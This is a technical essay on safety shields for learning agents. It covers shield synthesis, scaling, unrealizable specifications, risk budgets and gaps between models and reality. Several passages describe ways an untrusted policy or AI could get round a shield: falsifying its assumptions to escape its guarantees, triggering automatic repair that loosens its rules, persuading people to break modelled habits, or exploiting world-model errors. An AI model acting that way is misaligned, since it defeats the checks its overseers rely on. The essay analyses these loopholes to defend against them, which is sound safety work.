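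Omitting the dots doesn't weaken the safety guarantee as long as they have no effect on what the ghosts do. But a trillion states were still too many to analyse at once, so the researchers took further shortcuts that do weaken it. They looked only ten steps ahead, calculated the danger from each ghost separately before combining the results, and estimated how ghosts move by watching them in smaller mazes. The computer then had to analyse many separate models of about a million states each.

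| Maze | Ghosts | Analyses | Time | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 61 minutes | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

The shielded learner averaged a higher score in every maze over 300 training games, but it never won in the largest one. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon is too short to avoid being surrounded.

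Treating the ghosts separately can also hide a danger. Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end. If there were only one ghost, he could escape by running the other way, so each separate calculation gives a low risk, even though the two together are sure to catch him.

The shield also uses a relative threshold, permitting any move whose risk is at most a fixed multiple of the safest move's risk. If the multiple is 2 and the safest move has a 40 per cent risk, the shield permits a move with an 80 per cent risk. The experiment is good evidence that a shield can be useful in an environment with a trillion states, but nobody solved a safety game of that size.

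Symbolic methods save space without leaving anything out. Instead of listing the states in a set, the computer stores a formula that is true of exactly those states. If ℓ is the tank's level and p the pending inflow, the 15 winning states are the ones with a safe level and

2 ≤ ℓ + p ≤ 9

Eight independent tanks have 15⁸ winning states, about 2.6 billion, but eight such inequalities describe them all. The backward pass can work directly on formulas like these instead of on a list of states. The result is the same, so the guarantee is just as strong.

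Around 1990, Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke, Kenneth McMillan and colleagues verified systems with more than 10²⁰ states using symbolic methods, which represent sets of states as formulas. How well this works depends on the system. In the format they used, formulas often stay small when variables interact simply but can grow exponentially when, for example, the model multiplies two numbers.

Pranger and Könighofer report that their 2026 shielding software still stores every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to add symbolic synthesis. The usual algorithm for calculating risk improves its estimate step by step and may underestimate the risk if it stops too early. Their software now uses versions with a proven error bound, so the shield enforces its threshold.

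### Shields built from parts

If eight tanks are independent, each can be solved as a separate game. This takes eight copies of the small table, with 144 entries in total, instead of the 11 billion needed to solve them as a single game. Synthesis is harder when the tanks share something.

Suppose two small tanks share a pump that can supply only one of them at each step. In 176 combinations, each tank is in its own winning region and at most one has water on the way. One of these combinations is still lost. When both tanks are at level 2 with nothing pending, each tank's table permits only an order of 2, and the pump can't fill both orders.

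The separate tables don't keep the tanks out of this state. With both tanks at level 3 and nothing pending, each table permits an order of 0. If the policy orders nothing and customers draw one unit from each tank, both fall to level 2.

Engineers could avoid this by solving the joint game, which has 243 states. They could also let the tanks use the pump on alternate steps. Each tank then has its own game again, with 36 states because the model must include whose turn it is. Alternating scales well to many pairs of tanks, and the guarantee is still absolute, but the policy can no longer supply the same tank twice in a row.

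In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part's shield relies on assumptions about the other parts, which those parts must satisfy. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling used this method in 2025 to build shields for groups of agents.

Carr and colleagues apply a related idea to agents with limited sensors. They divide the model into smaller ones, compute a shield for each, and allow only actions that every shield permits. In their Obstacle task, an agent crosses a grid with traps. It doesn't know exactly where it starts or how far each move will take it, and it can see only whether it has reached the exit or a trap. In Refuel, a rover with noisy sensors must not run out of energy, and in Intercept, an agent with a limited view has to catch a robot before it escapes.

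| Task and setting | States in whole model | Time for whole model | States in each part | Total time for parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (10) | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle (16) | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle (20) | 401 | timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel (16, 18) | 4,609 | timed out | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Intercept (10, 1) | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Intercept (16, 1) | 49,235 | timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

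The ordinary method fails on a grid with only 401 states, whereas the *Pac-Man* shield, which could see the whole maze, used models with about a million states. Intercept is easier for its size, probably because its agent sees more and so has fewer possible states to track.

Carr and colleagues say their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could, but the state counts in their timing comparison suggest a smaller gain. The largest model they solved in parts has about 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest they solved whole, in the cases where they give both counts.

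They also prove that no action the combined shield permits can lead to an unsafe state. But their theorem does not guarantee that the combined shield always permits at least one action. In the example of two tanks with a shared pump, it can block every action even when each separate shield is correct.

### Short horizons

A shield can also postpone the computation until the system is running. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a shield that computes the risks in states the agent could soon reach, while the agent is on its way there, and tests it on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*.

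For eight tanks, a shield that looks two steps ahead examines about 4.3 billion transitions instead of 720 trillion. But it has to repeat this work at every step, and the amount of work still grows exponentially with the number of tanks.

A horizon that is too short also gives no lasting guarantee. For a single tank, looking two steps ahead permits the same actions as the full shield, but looking one step ahead gives only the crude safeguard that allows the tank to reach level 1 with nothing pending. For a new system, engineers may not know how far ahead to look until they have run the whole backward pass, the computation they wanted to avoid.

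Black-box Simplex guarantees permanent safety using a short horizon, but only if the system can reach a state that stays safe forever, such as a tank with its outlet closed.

Probabilistic shields often need a horizon for a different reason. If every step carries a small unavoidable risk of an accident, an accident is almost certain in the long run, so no shield can keep the total risk below a useful limit. Könighofer and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the risk over a fixed period, such as the length of the mission or the expected battery life. The shield's guarantee does not cover anything after that period.

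### Learned certificates

A certificate can be much smaller than the set of states it covers, because it shows why the system stays safe without listing the safe states. Several research groups train a neural network to propose a certificate, then use a solver to search for a state in which the certificate's conditions fail. If the solver finds one, the researchers add that state to the training data and train the network again.

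For the tank, suppose the learner first proposes that a controller can always keep ℓ + p between 1 and 9. The solver returns the counterexample (1,0), one of the three lost states. The learner then proposes a range of 2 to 9, with a rule that orders 2 units when the sum is 2 and nothing otherwise. Whether demand is 0 or 1, the next level is between 1 and 9 and the new sum is between 2 and 9. The solver finds no counterexample, which proves the claim.

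In a continuous system, the network usually represents a barrier function. When the system is also random, the network can represent a supermartingale, which is a function of the state whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. If such a function is never negative, starts at 1 and is at least 100 in every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 per cent. This bound has no time limit, unlike the *Pac-Man* shield's ten-step calculation.

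A badly trained network can't produce a false guarantee as long as the solver covers every state. But the solver has to check a neural network over a continuous space, and the computation can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Published tests have mostly used small systems. Đorđe Žikelić, Mathias Lechner and colleagues, for example, tested their method on an inverted pendulum, which has two variables. Researchers can check a larger system at a sample of states, but they need a further argument about the states in between to turn those checks into a proof.

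### The size of the policy

The computation needed to build a shield does not depend on the size of the policy network, because no step uses the policy's internals. Some learned certificates, however, prove that one particular policy is safe, so the solver also has to analyse that policy and start again whenever it changes.

Shielding can still work when an agent has an enormous range of possible actions. Nobody could list every command that a language-model agent might write, which rules out a pre-shield that lists the permitted ones. But a post-shield only has to check the command the agent proposes and have one safe replacement ready.

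The model still has to cover whatever a command can do. If the agent can message customers as well as order water, every customer whose response matters multiplies the number of states. The computation needed to synthesize a shield therefore depends on how much of the world the agent can affect, and developers tend to give more capable systems more access.

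## What to do when no controller can meet the specification

Even when a game is small enough to solve, there may be no controller that meets the specification. The small water tank has no such controller if its customers can draw up to 3 units per step, because the supply pipe delivers at most 2. Each backward pass marks more states as dangerous, and after five passes all 18 are marked. The winning region is therefore empty, and the specification is unrealizable.

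No controller can rule out the tank running dry, though it may never happen. In a finite safety game, the environment can win from every state in which the controller can't, and researchers call its winning strategy a counterstrategy. The simplest one here is to draw 3 units at every step. From level 7 with 2 units pending, this empties the tank within seven steps. Customers who react to the policy can break the specification sooner. If the policy first orders 2, they draw nothing for two steps and the tank overflows. If it first orders 0, they draw 3 units at every step and the tank is empty by the fifth step.

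When no controller can meet the specification, engineers can assume more about the environment, require less of the controller, prepare for states in which safety is no longer certain, or accept a small probability of failure.

### Finding the cause

A counterstrategy contains the reason for the failure, but for a realistic system it is often too large to read. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) describe unrealizable shields as the usual case and look for short explanations instead of full counterstrategies. Their method handles specifications about numbers, such as positions and speeds, that can take infinitely many values.

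In their smallest example, the environment picks an integer x at each step and the controller replies with an integer y. If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1. If x is 2 or more, the current y must be below x. Either rule is easy to satisfy alone, but if the environment picks 1 and then 2, the second y must be above 1 and below 2, and there is no such integer.

To find such sequences, the method writes out the specification for a fixed number of steps. A solver then searches for environment moves that violate it however the controller replies. If there are none, the method tries more steps. Rodríguez and colleagues call the result an unconditional explanation, because the environment's moves don't depend on the controller's. Drawing 3 units at every step is one example. Some unrealizable specifications have no unconditional explanation, so the method can also search for conditional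 ones, in which the environment reacts to the controller's earlier moves. Every unrealizable safety specification has a conditional explanation of some length, but finding it takes far longer.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested both searches on 16 specifications based on industrial benchmarks. The faster version of their tool took 3 to 7 seconds to translate the numbers into true-or-false variables, then 8 to 14 seconds to search 100 steps for an unconditional explanation. A conditional search took 6 to 89 minutes over just 10 steps, and at 20 steps it finished for only half of the specifications.

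They also describe a drone that must avoid obstacles in turbulent wind, for which no shield exists. One explanation is that the modelled wind is too strong, whatever the drone does. In another, the drone recovers from a first gust, and then a stronger gust from the opposite direction pushes it into an obstacle. This second explanation shows that the specification lets the wind reverse from one step to the next. Engineers may consider such reversals unrealistic and forbid them, but the solver cannot determine whether real wind behaves that way.

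### Stronger assumptions

The most common repair is to assume more about the environment, as in forbidding the reversal. For the tank, engineers might assume that demand is always 0, 1 or 3, and never 3 twice in a row. The shield must then store whether the last demand was 3, which doubles the number of states to 36. The backward pass leaves 26 of them, so the specification is now realizable.

One rule that works from all 26 states is to order 2 units whenever the level plus the pending inflow is 7 or less, and nothing otherwise. For example, if the tank starts at level 5 with 2 units pending, and customers alternate between taking 3 units and 1 unit, the rule orders 2 every time and the level alternates between 4 and 5.

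The guarantee now depends on the assumption. For example, level 2 with 2 units pending is a winning state if the last demand was not 3, but two demands of 3 in a row from there would empty the tank. The proof does not cover this case because the assumption rules it out.

It is therefore worth assuming as little as possible. Brenguier (2016), in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, warns that designers who write assumptions by hand may make them stronger than necessary. The tank's assumption is stronger than necessary because the same ordering rule also works if customers may draw 2 units at any time, as long as at least one demand of 0 or 1 comes between any two demands of 3. This weaker assumption covers many more kinds of customer without any change to the controller.

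Algorithms can also search for assumptions. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a method by Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Barbara Jobstmann that removes the fewest environment moves needed for the controller to win the game. This is efficient for safety assumptions, but finding the smallest set is NP-hard for liveness assumptions. The result is a list of things the environment must not do, and somebody still has to find out whether it will do them.

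Assumptions also create a loophole. In logic, "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold" is true whenever the assumptions are false, so a controller can satisfy it by making them false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured, and who can then keep the promise by injuring a player.

Suppose the tank's controller can also close the outlet, and the engineers assume that customers draw water at least once every ten steps. A synthesised controller could close the outlet for ten steps, making that assumption false, and then let the tank overflow without breaking the specification. An untrusted AI could also propose such a controller to a gatekeeper, together with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

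GR(1) synthesis, the restricted method that avoids doubly exponential time, partly closes this loophole. The controller must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. But it can still use the loophole to escape a liveness guarantee, for instance by never granting a request that it should eventually grant. A stricter check tests whether the environment can keep the assumptions whatever the controller does. Customers can always avoid drawing 3 units twice in a row, so that assumption passes. The assumption that they draw water every ten steps fails, because they can't draw anything from a closed outlet.

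### Weaker requirements

When no safe action exists, Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirements if possible. For the tank with unrestricted demands of up to 3, engineers could drop the lower limit and require only that the tank never overflows. That is easy to guarantee, but even a useless controller that never orders any water would meet this weaker specification.

Bloem and colleagues describe a similar problem with assumptions. In their example, a flight control system only has to work when fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If more arrive, a synthesised controller may stop serving planes altogether, because the specification no longer requires anything of it. They want controllers to keep meeting the guarantees as well as they can even then. Some methods limit how badly a controller may fail in proportion to how badly the environment breaks the assumptions.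 Others search for controllers that can tolerate a fixed number of violations and then recover.

In the tank example, at level 5 with 2 units pending, the shield based on the stronger assumption permits an order of either 0 or 2. If the assumption then fails and customers draw 3 units at every step, a policy that always orders 2 survives four of these demands. A policy that starts by ordering 0 survives only two, even though it satisfies the specification equally well.

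Engineers can also have an algorithm weaken the specification. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) built a shield that rewrites its own specification during operation. In one of their examples, a pump that removes water from a mine must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two requirements conflict.

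The repair works as follows:

1. A monitor notices that the environment has broken an assumption, and the system pauses normal operation.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has just happened.
3. A synthesis tool checks whether a controller can still meet all the guarantees.
4. If none can, the tool produces a counterstrategy, and the learning program weakens the guarantees until a controller can defeat it.
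5. The tool synthesises a new shield, and operation resumes.

The repaired specification for the mine requires the pump to run in high water only when there is no methane. The researchers also wanted high water to recede eventually. No controller could guarantee that, because methane might stay forever and keep the pump off. The researchers therefore added the assumption that methane is repeatedly absent for two consecutive steps.

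The learners trained under the original conditions and were tested in a mine where high water and methane did coincide. The learner with the adaptive shield met the repaired requirements in every test, with an average reward of −765. An ordinary learner with a fixed shield earned slightly more, −747, but failed every test. A fixed controller synthesised from the repaired specification passed every test with a reward of −1,018.

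In the second example, the Atari game *Seaquest*, the submarine's oxygen ran out twice as fast once it fell to a certain level. The adaptive shield kept enforcing the rule that oxygen must never reach zero, but dropped some of the requirements to reach divers. It passed every test with an average score of 59. A shield whose designers knew about the change in advance scored 76, and two learners trained to satisfy the safety constraint without a shield scored about 20.

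These are good results, but "passing" here means meeting the repaired requirements. When high water and methane coincide, the repaired specification lets the mine flood, which the original was meant to prevent. Choosing flooding over an explosion seems right for a mine, but in other systems people may not want a program to decide which requirement to give up. The system also has to be safe while it pauses for repairs, and the tank's customers would keep drawing water during the pause. Georgescu and colleagues say that the repair loop may be too slow for large specifications or frequent repairs.

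A hostile policy could exploit automatic repair by causing a violation of the assumptions, because the system responds to that by loosening the rules that bind the policy.

### A fallback outside the winning region

A system may also reach a state from which the shield can guarantee nothing. Könighofer and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand what the shield should do in that case. It could carry out a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or permit only the safest action available.

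A controller in a lost state may still meet its specification if the environment is not the worst possible, so it should keep trying. Bloem and colleagues point out that the flight control system may cope with many more than 100 planes unless they all declare an emergency together. For such states, Marco Faella recommends an admissible strategy, meaning one for which no other strategy does at least as well against every environment and better against some. For many common goals, an admissible strategy is no harder to compute than an ordinary winning strategy. In the tank with demands of up to 3, ordering 2 when the level is low is sensible even though it guarantees nothing, because the customers may stop drawing so much.

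Another option is to hand over to a person. Bloem and colleagues describe a controller that monitors whether the environment is following the environment's counterstrategy. The controller alerts a human operator a set number of steps before a violation could occur, but only if the counterstrategy is being followed. For the tank, it might call the operator after the second demand of 3 in a row. The operator must be able to do something the controller can't, such as close the outlet, and must have time to do it.

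### Accepting a small risk

Another approach is to give up certainty throughout. Sensors, for example, occasionally fail. Könighofer and colleagues consider it too optimistic to leave such failures out of a model, but assuming that sensors always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. They suggest giving each failure a probability and letting the shield permit actions whose risk is low enough.

The result depends heavily on the probabilities. Suppose a demand of 3 occurs on average once in 100 steps, and demand is otherwise 0 or 1. Under the rule that orders 2 when the level and pending inflow add up to at most 7, the tank in normal operation survives at least three demands of 3 in a row. If the demands are independent, the chance that a run of four starts at a given step is one in 100 million. But large demands may cluster, for instance on a hot day. If each one has an even chance of being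 followed by another, the chance of a run of four rises to one in 800. Engineers who know only how often large demands occur can't tell these two cases apart.

The usual probabilistic shield can exceed its risk limit even when its probabilities are correct, because it ignores the risk the policy has already taken at earlier steps. In Könighofer and colleagues' four-step example, the limit is 10 per cent, but the shield permits an action with a 10 per cent risk of disaster at every step, for a total risk of 34 per cent. The shield could forbid the risky action altogether, but in many systems that rule would leave no permitted actions.

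Tiny risks can also add up to a large one over a long period. If every decision carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the risk over a million decisions is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. An agent that makes one decision per second makes a million in less than 12 days, and a thousand copies of it together take about 17 minutes. To keep the total risk over those million decisions to 1 per cent, each decision could carry a risk of only about one in 100 million. Testing could hardly confirm a risk that low, since 95 per cent confidence would require about 300 million decisions without a failure.

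### Risk budgets

Several newer methods treat the total risk as a budget. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each step a risk allowance, and the sum of the allowances cannot exceed the total limit. The shield permits an action if the risk of taking it and then following a backup policy trained to minimize danger is within that step's allowance. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

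With a 10 per cent limit over four steps, each step might get an allowance of 2.5 per cent. The risky action, at 10 per cent, is then never permitted, although a policy could take it once and stay within the limit. If the number of steps is unlimited, the allowances have to shrink. They could start at 5 per cent and halve at every step, but by the twentieth step the allowance would be about one in ten million. The guarantee is strongest when the designer knows the probabilities. If the method estimates them from data instead, the guarantee is only statistical.

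le Court et al. let the policy decide how to spend its budget. Their shield adds a number to each state, which is the most risk the policy may still run. When the policy chooses an action, it also assigns a budget to each state that might follow. The average of these budgets, weighted by probability, must not exceed the current one. In the four-step example, the policy starts with a budget of 0.1. Disaster counts as a budget of 1, so a 0.1 chance of it uses up everything. If the policy survives the risky action, its budget is zero and it may take only safe actions from then on. A policy that has so far acted safely keeps its budget and can spend it later.

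This method keeps the total risk within the limit, and its policy can get arbitrarily close to the best reward that any policy within the limit could earn. Le Court et al. note that Jansen and colleagues' earlier probabilistic shield, tested on *Pac-Man*, has no such guarantee and can violate the safety requirement in practice. Their own method needs a known model. *ProSh* (2025) extends risk budgets to learners without one, but it limits expected harm with later harm given less weight, and its budget rules hold only approximately.

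### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield for absolute safety never has to block a policy that is already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that this no longer holds once the specification permits some risk. For every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states in which no shield can enforce the limit without blocking some safe policy.

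The proof uses a system that moves to one of two states, left or right, with equal probability. In either state the policy can choose a safe action or one that is certain to cause disaster, and the chance of disaster must not exceed 50 per cent. A policy that chooses disaster in only one state is within the limit, but one that chooses it in both is not. When the system is on the left and the policy proposes the disastrous action, whether the policy is safe depends on what it would have done on the right, which the shield can't observe. Blocking the action may interfere with a safe policy, but a shield that permits it in both states lets an unsafe policy through.

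le Court et al.'s method avoids the dilemma by making the policy commit itself before the system moves, since the policy has to divide its budget between left and right. The price is that the policy must have learned to set budgets, so this shield can't simply go around any finished policy.

Heck and colleagues keep shields that work with any policy and give up some permissiveness instead. They describe several kinds:

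- An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible wherever the system did not go. It adds up the risks taken so far and insists on the safest actions once another risk would exceed the limit. In the four-step example it correctly blocks the second risky action. But in the left-right example it lets the unsafe policy through.
- A pessimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It always enforces the limit, but in the experiments it permitted little more than a shield for absolute safety would.
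- A saturated shield enforces the limit and could not permit any further policy without breaking it. In the left-right example, one saturated shield permits the disastrous action only on the left, and another permits it only on the right.

Saturated shields always exist, but there is no general algorithm for computing one directly, so Heck and colleagues approach one gradually. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then permit each choice the policy has previously proposed if the worst possible policy would still be within the limit. They can do this before deployment, using a log, or between runs.

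The shield must not change during a run. In the left-right example, a shield that updated itself mid-run would permit disaster on whichever side the system had gone. Disaster would then be certain, even though each update would be safe by itself.

The experiments compare this constructed shield with others, including two older ones. In the rows below, the policy pursues reward without regard for safety. The fixed-threshold shield blocks any action that raises risk more than a set amount above the lowest achievable level. Each cell gives the actual risk, then the share of actions the shield permitted.

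| Task | Risk limit | Risk without shield | Absolute shield | Fixed-threshold shield | Constructed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 5% | 48% | 0%, 77% | 48%, 100% | 5%, 85% |
| Small drone grid | 20% | 24% | 0%, 21% | 24%, 100% | 20%, 66% |
| Large drone grid | 5% | 91% | 0%, 16% | 0%, 16% | 5%, 26% |
| Large drone grid | 20% | 91% | 0%, 16% | 14%, 92% | 20%, 74% |

The fixed threshold often either did nothing or was as strict as an absolute shield. In the last row it worked better than the constructed shield, permitting more with less risk, but its design didn't guarantee that. The relative threshold that Jansen and colleagues used did worse on these tasks. Every task had some policy with no risk, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the relative shield permitted no risky action.

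The constructed shields handled at least 700 decisions per second on models with up to 87,000 states. They may need a lot of data, though, since most took about 40,000 construction steps to come close to their final permissiveness. The guarantee also requires complete knowledge of the model's probabilities, which is hard to obtain outside a simulator.

### Capable adversaries

Useful specifications can be realizable even against a very capable adversary. A safety game already assumes that the environment plays perfectly. In Könighofer and colleagues' collision experiment, the second drone tries its best to hit the first, but a shield can still guarantee that it won't, because the model limits how the second drone can move. Making the second drone more intelligent would not affect this guarantee, though making it faster might.

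The policy's intelligence doesn't affect the calculation either, as long as its only influence is through the actions the shield checks. But assumptions about what others choose to do can fail. "Customers never draw 3 units twice in a row" describes a habit. A policy that can message customers might persuade them to break it, and an attacker who controls their taps certainly could break it. Engineers who take either possibility seriously have to drop the assumption, which leaves the winning region empty again.

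They can sometimes replace the habit with a physical limit. If they fit a narrower outlet that passes at most 2 units per step, the winning region has 14 of the original 18 states, however clever or hostile the customers are. This repair changes the tank but not the requirement. In computer systems, a spending cap or a missing network connection can be a similar limit.

Other ways of limiting the environment are less convincing against a capable opponent. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (2021) notes that synthesis often fails because no system works against all environment behaviours, and proposes limiting the environment's memory so that a controller can learn from what it has observed. That may suit a machine with a fixed routine, but an intelligent adversary can extend its memory by keeping notes. Assigning probabilities to the environment's moves is no easier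 to defend, because an attacker does not choose moves at random. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a risk budget against the worst adversary the model permits. However, the lowest achievable risk rises as that adversary can do more, and at some point no policy is within the budget.

Realizability also depends on whether the system can safely stop. An agent that handles a company's messages can always send nothing, so a rule against revealing customers' data is realizable no matter how skilled the attackers are. At worst, the agent becomes less useful. If the specification also requires the agent to answer every customer, there may be no controller that meets it. A power grid or an aircraft in flight can't safely stop, so an adversary with enough control over its surroundings can make even the safety requirement alone unrealizable.

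There is little systematic evidence about how often this happens. Rodríguez and colleagues' remark that shields are usually unrealizable applies to specifications as engineers first write them, and a modest change to the modelled wind may repair such a specification. A narrow physical system often has a useful winning region even against a worst-case adversary, because pipes and engines limit what anyone can do. For a general agent that deals with people and other software, few such limits exist unless engineers build them in, and each added limit also restricts what the agent can be used for.

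## Whether guarantees about a model hold in the real world

Even a controller with a large winning region can fail if the real system does something the model leaves out. Engineers can state exactly how the model must relate to the real system for the proof to apply.

### When safety carries over

Let H be the function that assigns to each real state x the model state that represents it. For the tank, H might round the exact water level down to a whole number. The model is a sound overapproximation if it meets three conditions:

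1. Every action that the model offers in state H(x) is available in the real state x.
2. If the real system can move from x to x′ under an action, the model can move from H(x) to H(x′) under the same action.
3. If x is unsafe, the model marks H(x) as unsafe.

*Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) calls a function that meets conditions 1 and 2 a "feedback refinement relation."

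The step-by-step safety proof for shields then also holds for the real system. Suppose H(x) is in the winning region and the shield permits an action. Condition 1 ensures that the real system can carry out that action. Condition 2 ensures that, whatever real state x′ follows, H(x′) is among the outcomes the model allows, so H(x′) is also in the winning region. Condition 3 then ensures that x′ is safe. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) proves that such a relation is also necessary if the controller is to work from the model's state alone, without knowing the exact real state.

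The small tank shows what can happen when a model breaks condition 2. Its shield is built on the assumption that customers draw at most 1 unit per step, so it classifies level 2 with nothing pending, written (2,0), as safe, although a demand of 2 would empty the tank at once. The shield also permits an order of 0 in (3,0), after which an ordinary demand of 1 leads to (2,0).

If engineers add a demand of 2 to the model and repeat the backward pass, (2,0) joins the lost states and 14 safe states remain:

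| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing pending | lost | lost | only 2 | only 2 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 | only 0 | only 0 |
| 2 units pending | only 2 | only 2 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 | only 0 | only 0 | lost | lost |

The policy now has to order water earlier. Suppose it is designed to store as little as possible, and customers actually draw 1 unit at every step. The old shield let it keep the level alternating between 1 and 2, but with the new shield the lowest it can manage is alternating between 3 and 4. Widening a model makes the proof more likely to apply, but it leaves the policy fewer choices, and if the model allows demands of up to 3, no safe states remain.

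### Where the gaps come from

Reducing continuous quantities to a finite list of states can introduce errors. Suppose the tank's level can take any value, the tank overflows at 10, and H rounds down. The original table is still sound if an order delivers exactly 2 units and demand is between 0 and 1. But a real pump might deliver anything from 1.8 to 2.2 units. The table accepts level 7 with 2 units pending, and H rounds a real level of 7.9 down to 7. If the pump then delivers 2.2 units and nobody draws water, the level reaches 10.1 and the tank overflows.

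To be sound again, the model must let that state lead to any level from 7 to 10, not just to 8 or 9. When every state is corrected this way, the winning region has 14 states and the policy has a free choice in six. Part of this loss comes from rounding, not from the pump. A level of 7.5 with 2 units pending is safe, but the model can't distinguish it from 7.9. A finer grid would recover such states but make the game larger. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, say that discretising a continuous system often loses a good deal of both precision and safety.

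Perception is harder to handle. If the tank's gauge may be wrong by up to 1 unit, engineers can include the error in the model. One rule that still works is to order 2 units whenever the reading plus the pending inflow is 5 or less, and nothing otherwise. But modelling the error this way requires a known limit on it, and nobody has one for a camera that must recognise pedestrians.

*GreenWAM* (2026) gives some idea of how perception fails in robots. It describes a system that predicts what a robot will see as it acts, and examines 20 randomly chosen failures in each of two settings. In familiar scenes, the system correctly predicted what would happen in 19 of the 20 failures but chose a bad action. A safety check based on its predictions could have caught most of those. In scenes with a changed appearance, 13 of the 20 failures came from errors in perception. Sometimes the system correctly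 predicted which object it would grasp but did not recognise that it was the wrong one. A check based on the same predictions would probably have missed many of these failures.

The observation can also be correct but incomplete. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that two histories can lead to the same reward prediction yet differ in something that determines which action is safe. A model trained to predict reward may discard that difference. For the tank, a partly blocked supply pipe would be a hidden state of this kind, because the level looks normal until an order arrives short.

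Other agents may also act in ways the model doesn't cover. Treating another agent as an adversary, as Pranger and Könighofer do in a grid world, is sound as long as the model includes everything that agent can physically do. This approach can be far too cautious around people, since most of them are also trying to avoid a collision.

Finally, systems change as brakes wear out and customers buy new appliances. The policy also changes, which changes the situations the system gets into. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, notes that current estimates of a learned model's error often assume that the data keep coming from the same distribution, or that the agent has explored every state. Neither assumption holds for an agent that is still learning. Delgrange imagines a warehouse robot that trained mostly in the main corridor and then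 discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never been there when forklifts were using it.

### Policies that find the errors

The robot in that example chooses the shortcut because the predicted reward is high, which is partly due to an error in the model. Any process that searches for the best predicted result will favour options whose results the model overestimates, so the risk can be much greater than the model's average accuracy suggests.

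Suppose the tank's customers draw 2 units once in 1,000 steps on average and exactly 1 unit otherwise, while the shield still assumes a maximum of 1. This error does no harm under a policy that orders 2 units whenever the level plus the pending inflow is 5 or less. Starting from level 5, the tank would stay safe even if customers drew 2 units at every step.

Now suppose the policy earns more reward at lower levels. Its best strategy behind the shield is to alternate between (2,0) and (1,2), ordering 2 in the first and nothing in the second. From either state, a single draw of 2 units followed by normal demand empties the tank within two steps. The tank therefore lasts about 1,000 steps on average, even though the policy isn't hostile and the assumption about demand is as accurate as before. The shield allows these low levels only because the model omits the draws that make them dangerous.

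Wang and colleagues make the same point about uncertainty estimates. A model may be well calibrated on average, meaning that events it gives a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. It may still be poorly calibrated for the plans a planner selects, because the planner picks those with the most favourable predictions.

In the best-known experiment, described in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs at the player, and then trained a small policy entirely inside the imitation. The policy learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from producing fireballs, and it could even make fireballs disappear after they had formed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that neither is possible in the real game. *World Models* (2018), a longer account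 of the work, reports that a policy trained in the most predictable version of the imitation gets a perfect score of 2,100 there most of the time, but does worse in the real game than a policy that moves at random.

Ha and Schmidhuber found that making the imitation more random made such exploits harder to find, but with too much randomness the policy could not learn anything. The tank example has a similar trade-off between making the model wider and keeping it useful.

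A model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, for systems with finitely many states and actions, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in their real order, or all policies score equally in either the model or reality. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because some pair of those is also in the wrong order.

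A small misranking may not matter, so the paper also calculates when large ones are impossible. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest amount by which the model can be wrong about the probability of any event in the next step. Then there is no pair of policies on which the model and reality disagree by more than ε in opposite directions, provided the effective planning horizon is at most

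H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

With ε = 1, the maximum reward for a single step, and an error of 1 per cent, this gives 11 steps. Cutting the error a hundredfold, to 0.01 per cent, keeps the model reliable for only 101 steps, about nine times as long. The bound is tight, so improving it requires further assumptions.

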